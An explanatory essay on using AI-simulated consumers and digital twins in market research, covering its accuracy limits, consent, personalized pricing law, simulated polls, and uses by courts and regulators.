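Suppose five coffee chains are each choosing between two new drinks, and each chain's panel has a 60% chance of picking the one customers prefer. The chance that all five chains pick the worse drink is about 1% if the panels make independent errors, but 40% if all five use the same panel.

Sharing a model can also hurt firms even when its choice is reasonable. Suppose four chains all launch the pumpkin latte that GPT-5 ranked highest, and 20% of customers like it best. The chains would split those customers, getting about 5% each. A chain that launched a different drink, also the favourite of 20%, would have those customers to itself. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model of firms hiring from one pool of candidates to show that firms sharing an algorithm can hire worse people overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate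 than each firm's own judgment.

Different vendors may use the same family of models. Bain's twins ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 and Shopify's simulated shoppers on Gemini 3 Flash. The wide range of valuations in Kireyev's hotel test suggests that firms using different models will often make different errors. But some preferences recur across models, such as those for big hotel chains and famous drinks brands. If retailers used simulated panels to decide what to stock, new brands would suffer most.

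Prices could also converge because a model asked what it would pay may simply repeat the shelf price, as one seemed to do for a laptop. Firms that relied on such answers would copy the market, and their prices would then enter the text used to train later models. A firm with unusually low costs might never discover that a lower price would raise its profits. This is plausible, but the pricing studies each compared one simulated panel with people, so they provide no evidence of how whole markets would behave.

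Price-fixing claims under American antitrust law generally require an agreement between competitors, and firms don't form one merely by consulting the same public chatbot. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. A central allegation was that the software used the landlords' private data. A vendor that fine-tuned one model on the confidential sales records of rival clients would resemble RealPage much more closely than a vendor that used only public text.

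Advocates can fairly reply that competitors have always bought the same sales reports and hired the same consultancies. Firms also have different costs and customers, and fine-tuning on a firm's own data should make its simulated panel differ from its competitors'. Fine-tuning protects a large retailer better than a start-up with no data of its own.

### Customers the model knows least

A task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), ranks simulated respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys that it considers. The task force finds them weakest for marginalised groups, culturally specific ideas and emotional subjects, partly because developers train public models to avoid controversial positions. It also suspects that simulated answers tend to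 be least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to survey, where simulation would save the most money.

An error in simulated demand can perpetuate itself. Suppose a firm simulates demand for a hair product among people barely represented in the model's training text. The simulated panel answers much as the majority would and shows little interest, so the firm drops the product. Because the firm then makes no sales to that group, neither its records nor the next model it fine-tunes on them will show the demand the panel missed. The mistake won't appear in the firm's accounts either, as a failed launch would.

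There is fairly good evidence that simulated consumers can misrepresent real ones. The Columbia twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and the simulated Russian shoppers got the pattern of store-brand purchases backwards. Changes over time cause a similar problem. *AI and Synthetic Data in Market Research* (2025), from Britain's Market Research Society, warns that synthetic data reflects sudden shifts poorly, such as the change in travel habits after COVID-19, because it is drawn from historical patterns.

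The task force also thinks simulation could help these groups, since simulated answers can suggest which groups deserve a larger human sample. Research Live's *MRS Delphi Group releases synthetic data report* similarly says that synthetic data can understate the variety within diverse groups, but that researchers who know this can still use it well.

### Results ordered in advance

A manager who has already decided to raise prices can keep changing the prompt until the simulated shoppers keep buying at the higher price. In Kim and colleagues' shelf experiment, simulated shoppers responded to price only once the prompt put them "on a tight budget". A prompt without those words is just as defensible, so the manager could use it without lying. According to Verian's *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, vendors rarely document how much such changes affect results, though Verian conducts human surveys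 and so has a stake in the question.

People have also long slanted surveys by wording the questions to suit the sponsor. But a discarded simulation may leave no record, unlike a discarded survey, which leaves an invoice and a dataset.

A simulated study is easier to audit than a focus group if the analyst kept every prompt and the vendor still offers the same version of the model, because anyone can then run it again. MRS's *Guidance on Using AI and Related Technologies* (2023) requires members to keep records of how they generated data, including the prompts, and to let clients check the quality of the output. The code that the International Chamber of Commerce publishes with Esomar, the global research association (ICC/Esomar, 2025), requires both client and researcher to make sure that published findings involve no undue selectivity. It counts a department of the researcher's own company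 as a client, so in principle an in-house analyst owes colleagues the same candour as an outside agency would.

### Consent to a twin

Someone who answers a survey about shampoo doesn't expect researchers to use her answers to simulate her responses to questions about insurance two years later. In *Code in Action*, an article for the Insights Association, the American trade body, Courtright argues that building simulated respondents from such answers may be a material change from the purpose researchers collected them for. She advises researchers to explain modelling and simulation clearly when they ask for consent, and to think carefully before using older data whose consent forms don't cover these uses.

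It is less clear how meaningful that consent is. The Insights Association concedes in *IA's Code In Action* that most participants probably don't know enough about synthetic participants to give informed consent. The minimum it sets is telling them that researchers may use their data in future studies, which would leave most people unaware that a twin might result. MRS is stricter and requires consent for any personal data that goes into a synthetic data model.

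Under the ICC/Esomar code, anyone reusing personal data must check that the new use fits the original purpose and honour requests from individuals who don't want their data used in other ways. Xuan and colleagues built twins from up to 1,000 Reddit posts per person. The members wrote those posts to talk to one another, so a research firm that copied the method would need clear grounds for using the posts to build a panel.

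MRS and Courtright both recommend anonymising the data first. This protects people but removes detail that a twin depends on. A retired midwife who keeps bees and lives in a particular village is easy to find even without her name. *Synthetic Data and Ethics*, the UK Statistics Authority's guidance on synthetic datasets in general, explains that data that copy the original less closely carry less risk of disclosure, but lose the relationships between variables and have fewer uses.

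How easily a firm can delete a person's data depends on how it built the twin. If it put the person's answers in a prompt, it can delete the file. If it trained a separate small model for each person, as Li, Wei and Wang did with Amazon reviewers, it can delete that model. If it trained one model on everybody's purchases, removing one customer's influence is hard, and MRS warns its members to get assurances from the supplier before promising deletion.

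Ownership of the twins is even less settled. The Columbia participants earned $37 each, and their twins can answer new questions indefinitely. The ICC/Esomar code gives participants the right to withdraw and, where feasible, to have their data deleted, but it has no rule on who owns a twin or whether the person it models should share in the income. Unlike an ordinary survey, a twin can answer questions the participant never saw and might have refused, which weakens a firm's possible defense that survey participants never earned royalties.

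The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, and its British version apply whenever a firm can link a twin's data to an identifiable person. The firm needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and has to respond when people ask to see, correct or erase their data. The GDPR is more lenient about reusing data for scientific research, and the European Data Protection Board has been drafting guidelines on how the law applies to such research. In a June 2026 response, EFAMRO and Esomar (2026), which represent the research industry, pointed to their own codes as protection for participants. If the more lenient rules cover commercial research, firms will find it easier to make twins from old surveys.

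### A price for each person

The ten shoppers and the water bottle show why a seller might want twins for pricing. At a single price of $18, six people buy and the profit is $72. If the seller knew each shopper's highest price and charged it, all ten would buy and the profit would be $130. Of the extra $58, $26 would come from the four shoppers who would otherwise have gone without, and $32 from the six who would have bought anyway and would lose all the benefit of paying less than the bottle was worth to them.

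Economists who defend personal prices stress the four extra buyers, but personal pricing needs accurate estimates. Nobody would buy if a twin overstated every shopper's limit by $2, whereas the profit would still be $110 if it understated every limit by the same amount. A cautious seller would therefore aim low and leave shoppers a little of the benefit. None of the twin studies described earlier tested such dollar estimates.

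Sellers can try surveillance pricing without a digital twin of each customer. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports a whistleblower's allegation that a ride-hailing app charged more when a customer's phone battery was low. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a suit alleging that its app showed customers in the car park lower prices than the store charged inside. Smalley notes that public evidence of the practice remains limited and that the grocery chain Kroger denies using personal data to change prices.

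US regulators are moving ahead of that evidence. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on personal prices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. According to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), the proposal covers prices based on personal data or on inferences, such as a customer's willingness to pay or likelihood of shopping around. A pricing twin would supply exactly these inferences. The proposal doesn't ban personal prices outright, but where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, the seller should disclose that the price is personal and what it is based on. The FTC would regard failure to disclose this as a likely breach.

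InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* notes that the proposal would also require sellers to verify that people consented to the collection of their data for pricing. A retailer that bought digital twins built from an old survey panel would probably not meet this requirement.

The FTC argues that informed customers could protect themselves, for example by opening a private browsing window or avoiding the seller. But a private window wouldn't help customers who log in to a loyalty account if the shop has already used that account to build a twin of them.

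In October 2026 the FTC (2026) also ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing and pay. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists them as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The orders are part of a study, not accusations of wrongdoing.

New York State already requires sellers to disclose algorithmic pricing, and *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) counted more than 60 state bills pending in April that would require disclosure or ban personal prices. Some states and cities go further than disclosure, and Smalley lists bans in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. On 12 November 2026 New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The ban exempts genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty schemes and student prices. That exemption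 will matter, because the bottle seller could set a list price of $30 and send nine of the ten shoppers personal coupons, so that each shopper pays the same price as before.

Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers don't have to explain how, so this duty is weaker than the FTC's proposal. The GDPR also gives people rights against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An insurance premium might have such an effect, but the price of a water bottle is unlikely to.

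The research industry's own rule is stricter than most of these. The ICC/Esomar code does not count acting directly on an individual to change her behavior as research, even if research data made it possible. Researchers must tell people about any such use before collecting the data and obtain separate consent for it. Setting a personal price with a twin built from someone's survey answers is such a use.

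### Polls without people

In 2026 the news site Axios reported, in a story on maternal health policy, that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. According to The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026), the findings came from a simulation by Aaru in which no people took part. Axios later added a note, quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, identifying Aaru as an AI simulation research firm.

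This can happen even when the original release discloses the simulation. 50+1 (2026), a site that collects polls, describes a "poll" release that revealed only at the bottom that Aaru had interviewed artificial agents. A hurried journalist can miss that disclosure and leave it out of the article. 50+1 excludes simulated polls from its collection, and *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) quotes a Pew Research Center official saying that Pew doesn't simulate public opinion at all.

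Rothschild and colleagues object, more basically, that simulated answers are estimates of what people might say, not observations of real people. Better accuracy wouldn't remove this objection. Policy-makers who treat these estimates as public opinion could claim a mandate that nobody gave them.

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, now excludes simulated respondents from its definition of participants. Researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created. The other codes concentrate on telling clients and readers:

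| Code or standard | Main duties for simulated answers | Who follows it |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR, 2026 | Label the answers as AI-generated, explain how, report the number of human responses | Members; AAPOR expects the same of all survey researchers |
| ICC/Esomar, 2025 | Tell the client, state the extent of human oversight, disclose any significant role when publishing | Esomar members and over 60 associations |
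| MRS guidance | Get the client's consent, keep records, mark each synthetic element, be able to demonstrate validity | MRS members and partner companies |
| ISO 20252:2026 | Have policies on AI and automation, and monitor their use | Agencies that seek certification |

Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252* reports that more than 400 agencies are certified. These rules give an honest agency a clear standard, but a software start-up that sells simulated panels may belong to none of these bodies. The codes also don't set a minimum accuracy, so a vendor could meet every duty in the table with a panel that predicts badly.

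### Advertising, courts and regulators

Existing advertising law covers some of the gap. American advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims, and "nine in ten shoppers prefer it" is false if no shopper answered. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 also prohibits testimonials from people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, so an advertiser couldn't present a simulated consumer's praise as a customer's. The same law applies to vendors' claims about their own products. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in tests. A firm that advertises a simulated panel as "90% accurate" should likewise expect to have to support that figure with evidence.

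In trademark disputes, American lawyers use consumer surveys to show that shoppers confuse two brands. A simulated panel with more brand knowledge than real shoppers, like GPT-5's coffee drinkers, would probably confuse brands less often, which would favour the company accused of copying. An expert witness also has to persuade the judge that the method is reliable, and the other side could easily challenge a panel whose answers change with the prompt.

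Two decisions from 2024 suggest how judges may approach the question, although neither involved a consumer survey. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline set into the ground counts as landscaping, and suggested that models could help judges establish the ordinary meaning of words, alongside dictionaries. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge considered testimony from an expert who had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't recall his prompts. The judge got slightly different answers from Copilot on different computers, and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that it may need a reliability hearing before it is admitted. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but a simulated survey would raise the same difficulties.

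Competition agencies that review mergers want to know where customers would go if one of the merging firms raised its price. Suppose 40 customers leave, and ten of them switch to the merger partner. The share that switches, called the diversion ratio, is 25%. If the partner earns $3 on each sale, then

value recovered per lost customer = diversion ratio × partner's margin = 0.25 × $3 = $0.75.

The merged firm gains more from raising prices when this value is higher. In the Coca-Cola test, simulated shoppers overemphasised the rival brand. A panel that did the same with the merger partner could put the diversion ratio near 100% and the value near $3, making a harmless merger look harmful. Listing every competitor might reduce the problem, and agencies can usually check the result against sales records and company documents.

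Regulators also test forms and labels, such as the summary of a loan's costs, on the public. Simulated consumers are unusually good at questions with a correct answer, so they could pass a form that confuses people. A failure would be more informative, because a form that a language model misreads will probably confuse many people too. The AAPOR task force likewise considers simulation safer for finding faults in a questionnaire before people see it than for replacing human respondents.

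Economists ask people what they would pay for public goods that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, researchers working for Alaska estimated that the median household would pay about $31 to prevent a similar spill, or $2.8 billion across some 91 million households. An overestimate of 86%, the size of the error for the chocolate product, would have raised that total to $5.2 billion. This famous estimate may also be in a model's training data, so matching it would be weak evidence that the model is accurate. Simulation could still let researchers cheaply try out different descriptions of the damage before interviewing anyone.

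Officials hold public consultations partly to hear objections they hadn't thought of. A simulated resident can't report that a new bus route would miss the clinic that opened last month. People could also use language models to flood a real consultation with fake comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Many repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot, but language models can now write millions of different ones.

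### Compared with a bad panel or no research

Human panels also produce serious errors. The polling firm YouGov had to retract a finding about churchgoing among young people, according to Novus' *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026).

Bad answers do the most harm when the true figure is small. Suppose a tenth of respondents answer yes or no at random. If 20% of people would really buy a product, the survey will show 23%, an error most firms could tolerate. If only 1% would, it will show nearly 6%. GPT-5's answers about coffee were off by about 20 points on average. A cheap human panel is therefore often the better choice for common behaviour, but neither panels nor models are safe for rare behaviour. Rothschild and colleagues note that online panels are still fairly cheap, so replacing them saves less than advocates suggest.

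The case for simulation is strongest where a firm would otherwise do no research, as with many product decisions. Suppose 30% of a firm's product ideas would earn $10 million each and the rest would lose $5 million each. Launching them all would lose an average of $0.5 million per idea, so without research the firm launches none. The accuracies below are invented and are the same for good and bad ideas.

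| Research | Accuracy | Average profit per idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 |
| Weak simulation | 55% | $0.08 million |
| Good simulation | 70% | $1.05 million |
| Human survey | 80% | $1.70 million |

The human survey is worth $650,000 more per idea than the good simulation, far more than a survey costs. If the gains and losses were a hundred times smaller, the survey would be worth only $6,500 more, and the firm might sensibly rely on the simulation.

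This calculation includes only the firm's profit. A bank that approves a confusing loan form based on a simulation doesn't pay for its borrowers' mistakes, and a shop that sets the wrong personalized price may lose one sale while the customer loses her privacy. For decisions like these, a firm's willingness to accept the risk is a poor guide to whether the evidence is good enough.
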